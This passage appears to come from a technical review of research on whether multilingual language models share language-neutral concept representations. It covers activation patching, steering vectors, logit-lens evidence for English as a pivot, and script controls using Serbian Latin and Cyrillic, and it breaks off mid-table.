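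The answer *limone* combines a concept from one prompt with a language from the other, but it doesn't prove that LEMON has a language-neutral representation. The model might instead have a French version of LEMON and a procedure for translating from French into Italian. This is the entanglement hypothesis from the first section.

In the second experiment, Dumas and colleagues patched the word to be translated instead of the quotation mark. They replaced the hidden state of the last token of *citron* with that of *Buch*, at a chosen layer and all later ones. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model wrote 书 ("book"). When they started later, it wrote 柠檬 ("lemon"), because the information about the lemon had already reached the quotation mark. Entanglement can explain this result too. Replacing the word's hidden states at nearly every layer is much like writing *Buch* in the French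 prompt, and a model that can process German could translate it.

### Averaging one concept over several languages

The third experiment was meant to separate the two hypotheses. Dumas and colleagues took the hidden states for BOOK from five prompts with different input and output languages, averaged them and patched in the average. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

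(1/k) Σ z(BOOK, ℓᵢ) = z(BOOK) + (1/k) Σ z(ℓᵢ)

The researchers argue that if a model represents concepts separately from language, averaging its representations of a concept across prompts in different languages should preserve the concept and blend only the language parts. If the two are entangled, the average should be an incoherent mixture that the model can't translate. Averaging gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than a single source prompt did. All the other models they tested this way also improved, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which Cohere trained to be multilingual. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages.

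This is good evidence for a shared component that the model can use, but weaker evidence against entanglement than the argument implies. If every state were exactly a concept part plus a language part, each language would supply the concept equally well, and averaging would help little except by blurring the language parts. The gain makes more sense if each state also has a residual, because averaging over five languages would cut the variance of independent residuals to a fifth. Dumas and colleagues similarly suggest that averaging acts like a majority vote because the model may represent a word's meaning correctly in only some of the languages. But residuals that differ by language are themselves a mild form of entanglement.

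An average of language-specific states could also be coherent. Even if the five states for BOOK were perpendicular to one another, their average would contain each of them at a fifth of its strength. If the model had separate procedures for translating German, Dutch, Spanish and Russian into Chinese, they could all contribute to the same answer, 书. This explanation is clumsy, since ten languages would need 90 procedures, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

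The five input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the target prompt asked for Chinese. One of the five states therefore came from the Chinese word for the concept, and the model might have copied that word.

The definition-writing test partly closes this gap. Dumas and colleagues gave the model a list of words with definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", followed by a word to define. They replaced that word's hidden states with an average for another concept, and the model wrote a definition. For English definitions, one set of averages came from definition prompts in Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean, so the English word was not among the sources. A second model scored how close each definition was in meaning to BabelNet's. Llama 2 7B's definitions scored about as well with the averaged states as when it was given the word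 normally, or slightly better. Copying a word can't produce a definition, so the patched state must have carried much of the concept's meaning.

Dumas and colleagues say that more complex concepts than theirs might behave differently, and they leave open whether concepts and languages are entangled in subtler ways. The models all date from 2023 and 2024, so the findings, especially the layer numbers, may not hold for current models.

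### When shared concepts appear during training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, applied the averaging test at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. Their set has 256 pairs of noun concepts, from human translations in 11 languages, and includes abstract and rare words. They scored the whole word the model wrote, whereas Dumas and colleagues scored only its first token.

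The average also excluded English and both languages of the target prompt. For example, the average used to insert the concept MILL into a French-to-English translation covered all 42 ordered pairs of Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese, so the model couldn't have copied *mill* from these prompts. When the target language was Chinese, though, the average still included Cantonese, which shares much of its written vocabulary with Mandarin.

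From early in training, the patched model wrote the intended word at least as often as the unpatched model did when asked to translate it, for most language pairs. To test whether the model first forms separate concepts for each language and only later merges them, Körner and colleagues also patched in states from prompts that merely copy an English word. If so, these English states should have worked earlier in training than the multilingual averages. The English states had an initial advantage when the output was English, but the averages were not far behind. When the output was Chinese or Russian, the averages did as well or better throughout training.

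The first available EuroLLM checkpoint had already been trained on about 48 billion tokens, roughly 1% of its training text, so we can't see what happened before then. When patching improves also depends on the training data. In OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on English text that accidentally included some other languages, patching with multilingual averages kept improving during training. In Apertus 8B, whose training data covers 1,811 languages, it worked at the first available checkpoint and hardly improved afterwards, but that checkpoint came after 210 billion tokens.

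EuroLLM largely fails to translate words from Swahili, which was not in its training data. Patching replaces the Swahili input with the concept taken from languages the model was trained on, so a higher score than in normal translation doesn't mean that the model has learned any Swahili. When Körner and colleagues took the source state from the same language pair as the target prompt, patching was no more accurate than normal translation and sometimes less so, particularly for languages with less training text. They suggest that some information from the original word remains after patching.

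Native speakers of English, Chinese and Russian then classified the answers that didn't match the expected word, though for Russian they covered only 111 concepts. Most mistakes were related to the right answer:

- a more general word, such as *drink* for *liquor*
- another member of the same category, such as *dress* for *skirt*
- an associated word, such as *arrow* for *archer*
- the right word in the wrong grammatical form

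A test of individual concepts counts *dress* as a failure, even though a direction such as CLOTHING minus TOOL might still be intact. In the last tenth of training, EuroLLM's developers added text translated among many languages rather than mainly to or from English. Exact matches increased during this period, but synonyms didn't. This is consistent with concepts that were already roughly shared gradually becoming more precise.

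Some of the apparent gains came mostly from resolving ambiguous words rather than from better translation. Given French *avocat*, which means both "lawyer" and "avocado", the unpatched model might answer *avocado*, while the patched model gave the expected answer, *attorney*. The other languages use different words for the two senses, so averaging favours the sense they share. Similarly, the unpatched model copied French *tour* into English, while the patched model wrote *tower*. Such disambiguation may also explain part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found. In translations from French and Spanish, however, patching produced more errors than normal translation for the least frequent concepts.

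### From whole hidden states to directions

Patching transfers everything in a hidden state, so it can't show whether a particular concept direction is shared. Steering can, because the researcher adds only the direction:

h′ = h + α n d/‖d‖

Here d is the concept direction, n is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, and α is the strength. Dividing by the length of d ensures that a vector from one language doesn't have a larger effect than a vector from another merely because it is longer.

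*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) estimated directions for 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty and deception, in six models. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each contrast, in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German. The two sides shared a setup, and each direction is the difference between the model's mean hidden states for the two sides. The setups were generated separately for each language, so the stories in one language were not translations of those in another, which avoids much of the repeated-item effect.

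A direction estimated without one language still separated the two sides in that language almost perfectly. For the median contrast, it correctly ranked a random pair of stories, one from each side, at least 99.7% of the time. But good separation doesn't guarantee that the direction is estimated precisely. With eight stories on each side, the median accuracy was 81–93%, depending on the model, but two directions estimated from different sets of eight stories had a cosine of 0.39–0.47. With 500 stories on each side, the cosine was above 0.99.

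Scherbakov and colleagues tested steering with prompts that concerned the theme of a contrast without favouring either side. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, staying relevant and being fluent, and the overall score was their harmonic mean. At the best layer and strength, the average was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.18 for Gemma 2 9B. For comparison, an answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 would get 1.2. The directions clearly influence what the models write, but these results don't show whether a direction estimated only from Chinese would work in English, because each direction was estimated from all five languages together.

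### Figurative language and the part that languages share

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, estimated directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm separately in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German by comparing figurative examples with plain image captions. They then asked four models to continue a plain caption and measured how often another language model found the intended figure of speech in the continuations. Across 408 combinations of model, category and language pair, steering with another language's direction raised the rate from 12.1% to 20.4%. Increases were statistically significant in 233 combinations, and decreases in six. The average gain was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor but only 1.0 for sarcasm.

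They also split each language's direction in two. The shared part is the average direction of the other languages, scaled to length 1. The language-specific part is what remains of the language's own direction after removing its projection onto that average:

r = d − (d·s) s

where d is the language's own direction and s the average of the others, both of length 1. They scaled r back to length 1 so that every vector had the same strength. The results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent of outputs with the intended figure of speech, were:

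| Language of the text | No steering | Random vector | Own direction | Other languages, one at a time | Shared part | Language-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 13.8 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 24.1 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 4.8 | 12.9 | 19.4 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 8.2 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
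| German | 7.8 | 7.6 | 20.2 | 27.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |

To test whether a direction from one language works in another, we compare it with no steering and with random vectors. We then compare it with the second language's own direction to see whether it works equally well. In Chinese, directions from other languages clearly worked, but their gain of 9.4 points was only about 70% of the gain from the Chinese direction. In German, they did better than the German direction. Liu and colleagues had only 200 German examples each for metaphor and irony, compared with up to 500 for most of the others, so the German direction may have been a poor estimate.

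Transfer also depended on which language supplied the direction and which received it. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali directions raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 points on average, while directions from other languages did not raise it in Bengali. When told explicitly to use the figure of speech, Qwen3-8B did so in only 20.8% of Bengali outputs, compared with 62.5% in English. Because the model has trouble writing metaphors in Bengali even when told to, the failure of steering there doesn't show that Bengali lacks the shared direction.

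Across all four models, the shared part matched or beat the language's own direction in 15 of 24 comparisons, and the language-specific part did worse than that direction in all 24. This is strong evidence that much of the effect comes from something the languages have in common. The result is more convincing because the language-specific part did worse even after being scaled up to length 1. If a direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the shared part, for instance, the language-specific part has a length of 0.6, so rescaling amplifies it by two-thirds.

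The language-specific part sometimes helped. For Italian metaphors in Qwen3-8B, it raised the rate by 48.0 points, compared with 27.8 for the shared part. But each language's examples came from different datasets, so the language-specific part may reflect the Italian data rather than the Italian language.

It is also unclear how far the shared part represents a particular figure of speech. In a further control, Liu and colleagues steered with the average direction for the other categories instead of the intended one, for example using idiom, irony and sarcasm to steer towards metaphor. On English and Chinese text, this still produced a gain of 6.7 points, compared with 9.2 for the right category, so nearly three-quarters of the effect didn't require the right category. That part could come from a general tendency towards figurative or expressive writing, or from the difference between such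 texts and image captions.

Liu and colleagues ran a small follow-up that makes the captions a less likely explanation for the metaphor results. They estimated new directions from 50 pairs of metaphorical and literal sentences with roughly the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". The Chinese direction raised the rate of English metaphors from 30% to 83%, and the English direction raised the rate of Chinese metaphors from 49% to 83%.

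Steering also raised the share of largely incoherent outputs from 1.5% to 20.9% across all transfers in Qwen3-8B. The share of outputs with the intended figure of speech rose by 11.4 points, or by 9.4 points if we count only outputs that remained understandable.

### Antonyms without a change of language

A direction extracted from one language can also encode that language. If a French direction for "opposite" makes the model write French antonyms in an English text, the concept has transferred, but the direction also contains information about French. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, separated the effects of concept and language for seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, they studied attention heads, the components of a layer that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones.

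They built two kinds of vector by summing the outputs of a few attention heads, averaged over prompts that illustrate a relation. For function vectors, they chose the heads whose outputs did most to restore the right answer when patched into a scrambled prompt. For what they call concept vectors, they chose heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts illustrated the same relation, whether the prompts were in English, in French or in multiple-choice format. In each of the four models, the top ten heads for function vectors and the top ten for concept vectors shared at most one head.

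The test prompt mixes three English antonym pairs with two translations from English into French, then gives a new English word. For *salty*, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave *sweet* a probability of 2%. Adding the antonym function vector from English prompts raised the probability of *sweet* by 56 percentage points. Adding the function vector from French prompts instead raised the probabilities of *su* and *dou*, apparently the beginnings of the French antonyms *sucré* and *doux*. Adding the concept vector raised the probability of *sweet* by 49 points when the vector came from English prompts and by 54 when it came from French prompts.

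The drift may come partly from how the vectors are built. A function vector is an average with nothing subtracted, unlike a difference of means, so its French part remains. Concept vectors are also averages, but Opiełka and colleagues built them from attention heads chosen for responding similarly across formats. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts, so function vectors also seem to carry a general signal for translating or writing in a foreign language.

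In a further test, the prompt mixed Spanish antonym pairs with translations from Spanish into English. Given *vivo* ("alive"), the model should answer *muerto* ("dead"). Concept vectors from English prompts steered Llama 3.1 70B towards Spanish antonyms rather than English antonyms or translations. The effects were smaller than in the first test. The model apparently took the antonym relation from the vector and the language from the prompt.

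However, the concept vectors had almost no effect in prompts without examples. They could strengthen a relation that the prompt already illustrated, but couldn't introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues also patched head outputs from French prompts into scrambled English ones. The most influential head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average. None of the concept-vector heads, whose representations were the most alike across languages, was among the top five, so a test based on similarity alone would have missed the heads that contributed most to the answer.

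### Controls for steering between animals and tools

None of these experiments steers with ANIMAL minus TOOL, but they suggest how to do it. A researcher could estimate the direction from English words and add it while the model continues a French sentence that either an animal or a tool could complete, such as *Dans la grange, il y a* ("In the barn, there is"). The researcher would then measure the share of continuations that name an animal in French, and count those that name one in English separately because the model has also switched languages.

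Because of the repeated-item effect, the fairest test counts only French animals whose English equivalents were not in the estimate. All the vectors should have the same length and enter at the same layer and positions. The researcher can then compare the English direction with several alternatives:

| Comparison | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| No steering | How often the model names an animal anyway |
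| Several random vectors | Whether any disturbance of this size has the same effect |
| English direction for an unrelated contrast, such as PLANT minus VEHICLE | Whether any meaningful direction from a word list has the same effect |
| English direction with its sign reversed | Whether the model then names more tools |
| French ANIMAL-minus-TOOL direction | Whether transfer from English is as strong as steering within French |
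| A French instruction to name an animal | How readily the model can produce the desired answer |

Random vectors are the easiest of these controls to pass. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions the model uses, so it may have little effect at a strength where any real difference between words would change the output. The unrelated contrast is a stricter test, as the experiment with mismatched figures of speech showed.

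To compare steering directions fairly, the researcher should test them over a range of strengths. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's rate on English metaphors fell from 65.0% at a strength of 1 to 45.5% at a strength of 2, where most outputs were incoherent. If the French direction works best at a lower strength than the English one, a test at a single strength could make either look better. The researcher should choose the final setting on prompts that are not part of the test.

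## Is the shared space organised around English?

If a vector averaged over several languages can make a model write the right Chinese word, the languages share something that the model can use. What they share could be neutral between languages or the English version of the concept. Llama 2 was an obvious model to test for an English-centred space, since English makes up 89.7% of its training text and Chinese only 0.13%.

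### English words in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues asked whether Llama 2 uses English as an internal pivot when neither the input nor the output is English. They used the logit lens, which decodes the hidden state at each intermediate layer with the model's final output layer, giving next-token probabilities as if the model had stopped at that layer.

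Wendler and colleagues tested the model on three tasks. In the translation task, the model translates a word, such as French *fleur* ("flower") into Chinese 花, using prompts like those in the patching experiments. In the repetition task, it copies a Chinese word, and in the cloze task, it supplies the word missing from a sentence. They chose 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of both words directly. They also used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, after removing those that share a first token with the English word.

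When Llama 2 70B translated into Chinese, the logit lens showed almost even probabilities across the vocabulary in the first 40 of the model's 80 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word had the highest probability. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The word in the input language had no noticeable probability at any layer, so the English phase was not just a delay in switching languages. Mistral 7B behaved the same way, and so did Llama 2 7B when it translated into Estonian.

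Repetition in Chinese was an exception, because the probability of the Chinese word rose with or before that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language's words are single tokens. But Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers on this task, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

### A space closer to English words

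Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English output tokens than to those of other languages. English would then be a pivot in meaning rather than in vocabulary. They don't conclude that the model translates the input into English and then starts again.

Their evidence for this reading is a measure they call token energy. It is based on the average squared cosine between a hidden state and all the unembedding vectors, relative to the same average among those vectors themselves. Token energy stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Much of a middle-layer state therefore lies in directions that barely affect the next-token scores. Later layers can still use this information, but the logit lens doesn't show it.

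Even the part that the lens detects need not be English, because the log-odds of *flower* against 花 depend on the two unembedding vectors as well as the hidden state. Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept and the second the language, with invented vectors γ(*flower*) = (2, −1) and γ(花) = (1, 2). A state of (3, 0) has no language component, but it gives *flower* a score of 6 and 花 a score of 3, which makes the English word about 20 times as likely as the Chinese one. If later layers add 2 to the language coordinate, the scores become 4 and 7, and the Chinese word is then about 20 times as likely as the English one.

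The English word scores highest in the middle layers of this example only because its output vector has a larger concept component. Wendler and colleagues give a similar explanation and attribute the difference to the amount of English in the training data. Their results therefore establish an English bias in how concepts relate to output tokens, but not that the hidden states for *fleur* and 花 are arranged around the one for *flower*.

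### English routing in open-ended text

Schut and colleagues argue that language models are English-centred in a stronger sense. They studied four models whose developers list different numbers of training languages: one for Gemma 2 27B, five for Mixtral 8x22B, eight for Llama 3.1 70B and 23 for Aya 23 35B. For each of 72 words, they wrote ten prompts in each of five languages. The word was a possible completion of each prompt, but not the only one. For example, "She took a" can continue with *bus* or *walk*.

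The models generated 720 sentences, and GPT-4o compared each word with the English words that the logit lens found while the model was producing it. If the best match was an exact translation or a close synonym, the word counted as routed through English. Averaged over Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, this happened for 68% of words in Mixtral and 55% in Llama. For Mandarin, the rates were:

| Model | Listed training languages | Mandarin words routed through English |
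|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

Schut and colleagues suggest that more multilingual training reduces routing through English, and that smaller models may rely on it more. Size can't be the main reason, because Aya has half as many parameters as Llama but routes through English less often.

Routing also depended on the type of word. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but Llama and Aya rarely routed prepositions, determiners or conjunctions that way. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words *water*, *lake* and *sun* appeared before the French nouns, but no English equivalent appeared before *du* or *le*. A concept set made up of nouns would therefore overstate how much the model as a whole routes through English.

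The percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. The search covered only English words, so we don't know how often a French word appears while the model writes Dutch, or how often the target word appears in romanised form. The matching was also loose. One example in the instructions to GPT-4o accepts *how* as a close synonym of Dutch *waarop* ("on which"). And when a word has the same spelling in both languages, such as Dutch and English *water*, we can't tell from the lens whether the model is routing through English or has selected the Dutch word early.

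### English vectors and non-English sentences

In their steering experiment, Schut and colleagues added two vectors to the hidden states. They used a topic vector, such as the difference between sentences about love and sentences about hate, to change the subject, and a language vector to keep the output in the chosen language. They counted steering as successful if the sentence contained the target word and the model didn't repeat itself.

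English topic vectors generally worked better than those from any other language, including the language the model was writing in. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer, although the results use the best layers for each condition. Topic vectors for the same concept had cosine similarities of about 0.8 across languages, and adding the language vectors raised them further.

Schut and colleagues reason that if the space were universal, vectors from every language should steer equally well. English vectors steered better, so they conclude that the models choose content words in a largely English space. A further experiment seems to support this conclusion. They took the same question about a country's capital in two languages and mixed the hidden states, and the models usually still gave the right city. When one of the languages was English, the models tended to answer in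 English.

### Other explanations for the English advantage

The inference holds only if English vectors are estimated no more accurately than the others. If every language had exactly the same concept direction, an estimate with reliability r would have an expected cosine of about √r with that direction. With r at 0.9 for English and 0.7 for French, an English vector would push the model about 13% further along the shared direction than a French vector of the same length. English vectors would then steer French text better than French vectors do, even though the space isn't organised around English.

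The observed cosine of 0.8 limits how much of the English advantage noise can explain. If the errors are independent, the English and French reliabilities must multiply to at least 0.64. At the extreme, English has a reliability of 1 and French 0.64, and the English vector pushes 25% harder. That may or may not be enough to produce the advantage, because success can change sharply with steering strength. The limit would be looser if the errors were similar across languages. This could happen for words without a natural opposite, for which Schut and colleagues used a general set of contrasting sentences. The English vectors may also simply have been longer, because their formula doesn't scale the topic vectors to a common length.

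A preference for English in the output layer could account for the English words in the logit lens and the English answers to the questions about capitals. Schut and colleagues note that models often reply in English when they shouldn't. But this preference can't easily explain why English vectors are better at producing German words, because a push towards English tokens should get in the way. The main exception is words with shared spelling. Fourteen of the Dutch target words, and roughly as many of the French ones, are identical to the English words, so a vector that only promotes the English word would count as a success in those cases. Repeating the comparison without those words would remove the problem.

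Poor translations are another possible cause. Awkward French example sentences damage only the French vector, whereas an awkward French prompt makes steering harder for English and French vectors alike. The published word table gives some reason for concern. The English sentences for GIVE all use *give*, while the French ones also use *dire* ("say") and *partager* ("share"). For TAKE, the Dutch sentences include *maken* ("make") and *zorgen* ("take care"). A vector from such sentences points partly towards other concepts. Native speakers corrected the data, but a corrected sentence may still not express the intended concept.

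Vectors from languages other than English can also work better than a language's own vector. In the figurative-language experiments by Liu and colleagues, vectors from other languages worked better in German than the German vector did. Some of English's advantage may therefore come from cleaner examples. Schut and colleagues' result is evidence that vectors from different languages are not interchangeable in practice, but it is much weaker evidence that English is the centre of the space.

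### Averaging fits both accounts

Dumas and colleagues found that averaging a concept over several languages helped models translate it, which might seem to favour a neutral space. But suppose that every language ℓ represents concept c as the English vector e(c) plus an independent deviation r(c, ℓ). The average over k languages is

e(c) + (1/k) Σ r(c, ℓᵢ)

As k grows, the deviations cancel and the average approaches e(c), so averaging would improve translation in an English-centred space too. Leaving English out of the average doesn't change this, because the other languages' vectors already contain the English vector.

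An English state should then be at least as good as such an average. In the training study by Körner and colleagues, when the output was Chinese or Russian, averages that excluded English did as well as or better than states from English prompts. This is only weak evidence against an English centre in EuroLLM, because the English states came from prompts that copied a word, while the averages came from translation prompts.

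### Models with less English in their training

If English is central because it dominates the training text, a different mixture of languages should change the result. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) tested this on LLM-jp, a model trained on Japanese and English. The model's middle layers decoded mainly to Japanese and hardly relied on English. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found no English stage in the middle layers of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models, which have a less English-centred training mixture.

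In the patching experiments, averaging across languages also improved translation in Qwen1.5 7B. Together with the Qwen result, this suggests that a model can use a shared concept component without an English stage that the logit lens can detect. That makes a neutral space more plausible for Qwen, though it doesn't rule out a space organised around another language, such as Chinese.

More recent evidence shows how much lens readings can depend on the last few layers. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to the first reasoning token in models that write out their reasoning before answering. On English science questions, two Japanese models, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, had similar readings through most layers, but near the end Swallow moved towards English tokens and CAT-Thinking towards non-English ones. The study treats these readings as suggestive rather than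 causal, and it couldn't separate Japanese from Chinese tokens because the languages share many characters.

These models all differ in tokenizer, size and training text as well as language mixture, so comparisons between them can't isolate the effect of English.

### When another language changes English

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, controlled for those differences. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, using the same architecture, tokenizer and source of text. Some learned only English, while others learned English and one second language: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. They asked whether the second language changes where English concepts lie relative to one another.

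Separately trained models have different coordinates, so the researchers fitted a rotation between each pair of models using 3,000 common English words. They tested it on 1,000 other English concepts and 50 contrasts, such as red against white. For each contrast, they projected every concept onto the line between the two endpoints in each model and averaged the absolute differences between the models' projections. They then subtracted the average difference between English-only models that varied only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. This left the excess difference associated with adding a language.

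Adding a second language means either training for longer or replacing some of the English, so they ran both comparisons. They also repeated each comparison with no English documents in common. The table gives the median excess over the eight languages:

| What the models have in common | English steps: English-only / bilingual | Total steps: English-only / bilingual | Excess with the same English documents | Excess with different documents | Average difference between seeds |
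|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 2.26 |
| Amount of training | 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 3.20 |

All 32 comparisons were above the average for the seeds, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one language. But the median excesses are only 7–17% of the ordinary difference between two English-only models. The estimate of that difference comes from only three independent pairs of models at each training length, and each bilingual condition has only one seed. The direction of change for an individual concept, such as *wedding dress* moving towards red or white, is therefore less certain than the overall excess.

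The two main comparisons leave different explanations open, because the bilingual model either trains for twice as long on the same amount of English or trains for the same time on half as much English. Comparing English-only models trained for 1,500 and 3,000 steps would show how much of the excess training length and English exposure can produce without a second language.

Averaged over the comparisons with shared documents, the excess was 0.386 in the hidden states and 0.014 in the token embeddings, the vectors the model starts with. Ordinary seed differences are also far smaller in the embeddings. Relative to those differences, the excess is similar in both, at about 14% in the hidden states and 11% in the embeddings. The effect was largest in the middle layers, and this was still true when Mukherjee and colleagues scaled all vectors to the same length.

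Most of the test concepts concern culture, including religion, food and family, but a second language seems to rearrange English concepts generally. A control set of 100 ordinary physical words, such as body parts, had an average excess of 0.483, even higher than the average for the cultural concepts.

If this holds, the second language also influences English, at least in small models trained on equal amounts of both, so English is not a fixed framework that the other language attaches to. The study didn't measure whether the second language's concepts move closer to the English ones, so the shared space could still have English near its centre. It also didn't test outputs. A language that makes up 0.13% of the training text, like Chinese in Llama 2, may have much less influence than one that makes up half.

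### Similarity patterns with and without a centre

A better test would compare all the languages with one another, not just each language with English. Suppose the true ANIMAL-minus-TOOL direction in each language is a common direction plus an independent deviation, and let a(ℓ) be the cosine between language ℓ's direction and the common one. The cosine between two languages is then a(ℓ₁) × a(ℓ₂). For English, French and Chinese, the researcher can calculate

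C(English) = cos(English, French) × cos(English, Chinese) / cos(French, Chinese)

which equals a(English)². If English is the centre, its direction is the common direction and C(English) is 1. French and Chinese then resemble each other only to the extent that both resemble English. Drawn as a diagram, the languages form a star with English in the middle. In a neutral space, English has its own deviation, and its value of C is no higher than that of other languages.

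With invented values, a neutral space might have a(ℓ) = 0.8 for all three languages, and an English-centred space might have 1 for English and 0.8 for the others:

| | English–French | English–Chinese | French–Chinese | C(English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral space | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| English-centred space | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Noise can produce the English-centred pattern exactly. If all three true directions are identical but the reliability is 1 in English and 0.64 in French and Chinese, the expected cosine is 0.80 between English and each of the other languages, and 0.64 between French and Chinese. The researcher must therefore correct each cosine for reliability before calculating C. Here the correction would make all three cosines 1, the correct result for a shared direction with no special language.

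The concept set can also create a star with English at its centre. If a researcher starts with English words and translates each into French and Chinese, both translations should match the English word better than they match each other. Repeating the test with a list written first in French would show whether the centre moves to French. The test should also include languages that are not closely related to English.

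In Llama 2 7B, Xu and colleagues found that the non-English directions for values such as fairness were closer to one another than to the English ones, so the directions were not centred on English. This is striking in a model trained on so much English, even allowing for the effects of machine translation.

### Transfer with equally reliable vectors

Steering could test the same accounts if the vectors were equally reliable. A researcher could reduce the number of English examples until the English vectors are only as reliable as the French and Chinese ones, scale all the vectors to the same length, and steer German text with each. English vectors should have no general advantage if the space is neutral, but if it is centred on English, they should steer every target language better than vectors from other foreign languages do. For example, English vectors should work better on French text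 than Chinese vectors do, and better on Chinese text than French vectors do.

Whether an English vector also works better than the target language's own vector depends on how the model uses the direction. If German text depends on a specifically German direction, an accurate German vector should still work best. The English vector should work better only if the later layers respond more to the English direction even when the model is writing German. Schut and colleagues' finding would be strong evidence for this if it persisted with matched vectors and without words spelled alike.

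### A centre that moves with the training mixture

The most direct test is to train models on different mixtures of languages. If dominance in the training text creates the centre, a model trained on 90% French text should have a French centre, and one trained on equal amounts of several languages should have none. If English stayed central in all of the models, the cause would more likely be the word lists, loanwords or some other property of the test.

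*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) is well suited to part of this test. It trains small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varies the English share from 90% down to 20%, where all five languages have equal shares. The tokenizers are trained on equal amounts of each language, so the English-heavy models don't also have an English-heavy vocabulary. Adding models trained mostly on French or Chinese would show whether any centre in the shared space moves to the dominant language or only weakens as the English share falls.

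Researchers should look for that movement in the concept directions as well as in the logit lens. A model trained mostly on French might develop French output vectors with larger concept components, for the reason Wendler and colleagues propose for English. The lens would then show French words in the middle layers even if the other languages' directions were no closer to French than to one another.

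## Effects of script

English, French and Spanish share an alphabet, and many of their words look alike, such as *animal*, which has the same spelling in all three. If a model's ANIMAL-minus-TOOL directions agree across these languages, some of the agreement may come from spelling. Lower agreement with Chinese or Hindi may also reflect the script rather than the concepts, and a space that seems organised around English might be organised around the Latin alphabet. Adding more languages doesn't separate these explanations, because languages with different scripts usually also differ in ancestry, grammar and amount of training text.

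### One language in two scripts

Digraphia, the use of two scripts for one language, lets researchers change the script without changing the language. Serbian speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts one into the other, so *lopata* ("shovel") becomes лопата. Conversion from Cyrillic to Latin is entirely mechanical, but the reverse needs care with a few words. Latin *nj* usually stands for one Cyrillic letter, as in *konj* (коњ, "horse"), but it stands for two in *injekcija* (инјекција, "injection").

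A Serbian sentence means the same thing in Latin and Cyrillic script, but a model may treat the two versions differently. Its training data probably contains more Serbian in one script than in the other, and the two spellings produce different tokens. Changing the script also changes which other languages an isolated word could belong to. *Pas* ("dog") could be the French word, while пас could be Russian for a pass in football.

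### Overlap between Latin and Cyrillic sentences

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used this control on Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The study has 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne decomposed the hidden state of each sentence's final token with a sparse autoencoder and compared the sets of active features, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity:

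J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The feature overlap between two sentences is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in at least one. Averaged over all models and layers, it was 0.58 for the same Serbian sentence in the two scripts, 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts, and 0.19 for unrelated Serbian and English sentences.

The final token of an ordinary sentence is a full stop, which is the same in both scripts. This may raise all the overlaps, including those for unrelated sentences, so the gap between 0.58 and 0.28 is more informative than 0.58 alone. That gap must come from the earlier tokens, where the letters differ.

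A model might also have learned to link the two versions because some texts exist in both scripts. To check this, Karne compared an original in one script with its paraphrase in the other, a combination unlikely to occur in the training text. The overlap was still 0.47.

Karne also concludes that changing the script alters the features less than paraphrasing does. That holds only for the larger models:

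| Model size | Same sentence, two scripts | Paraphrase, both Latin | Paraphrase, both Cyrillic | Unrelated sentences, two scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
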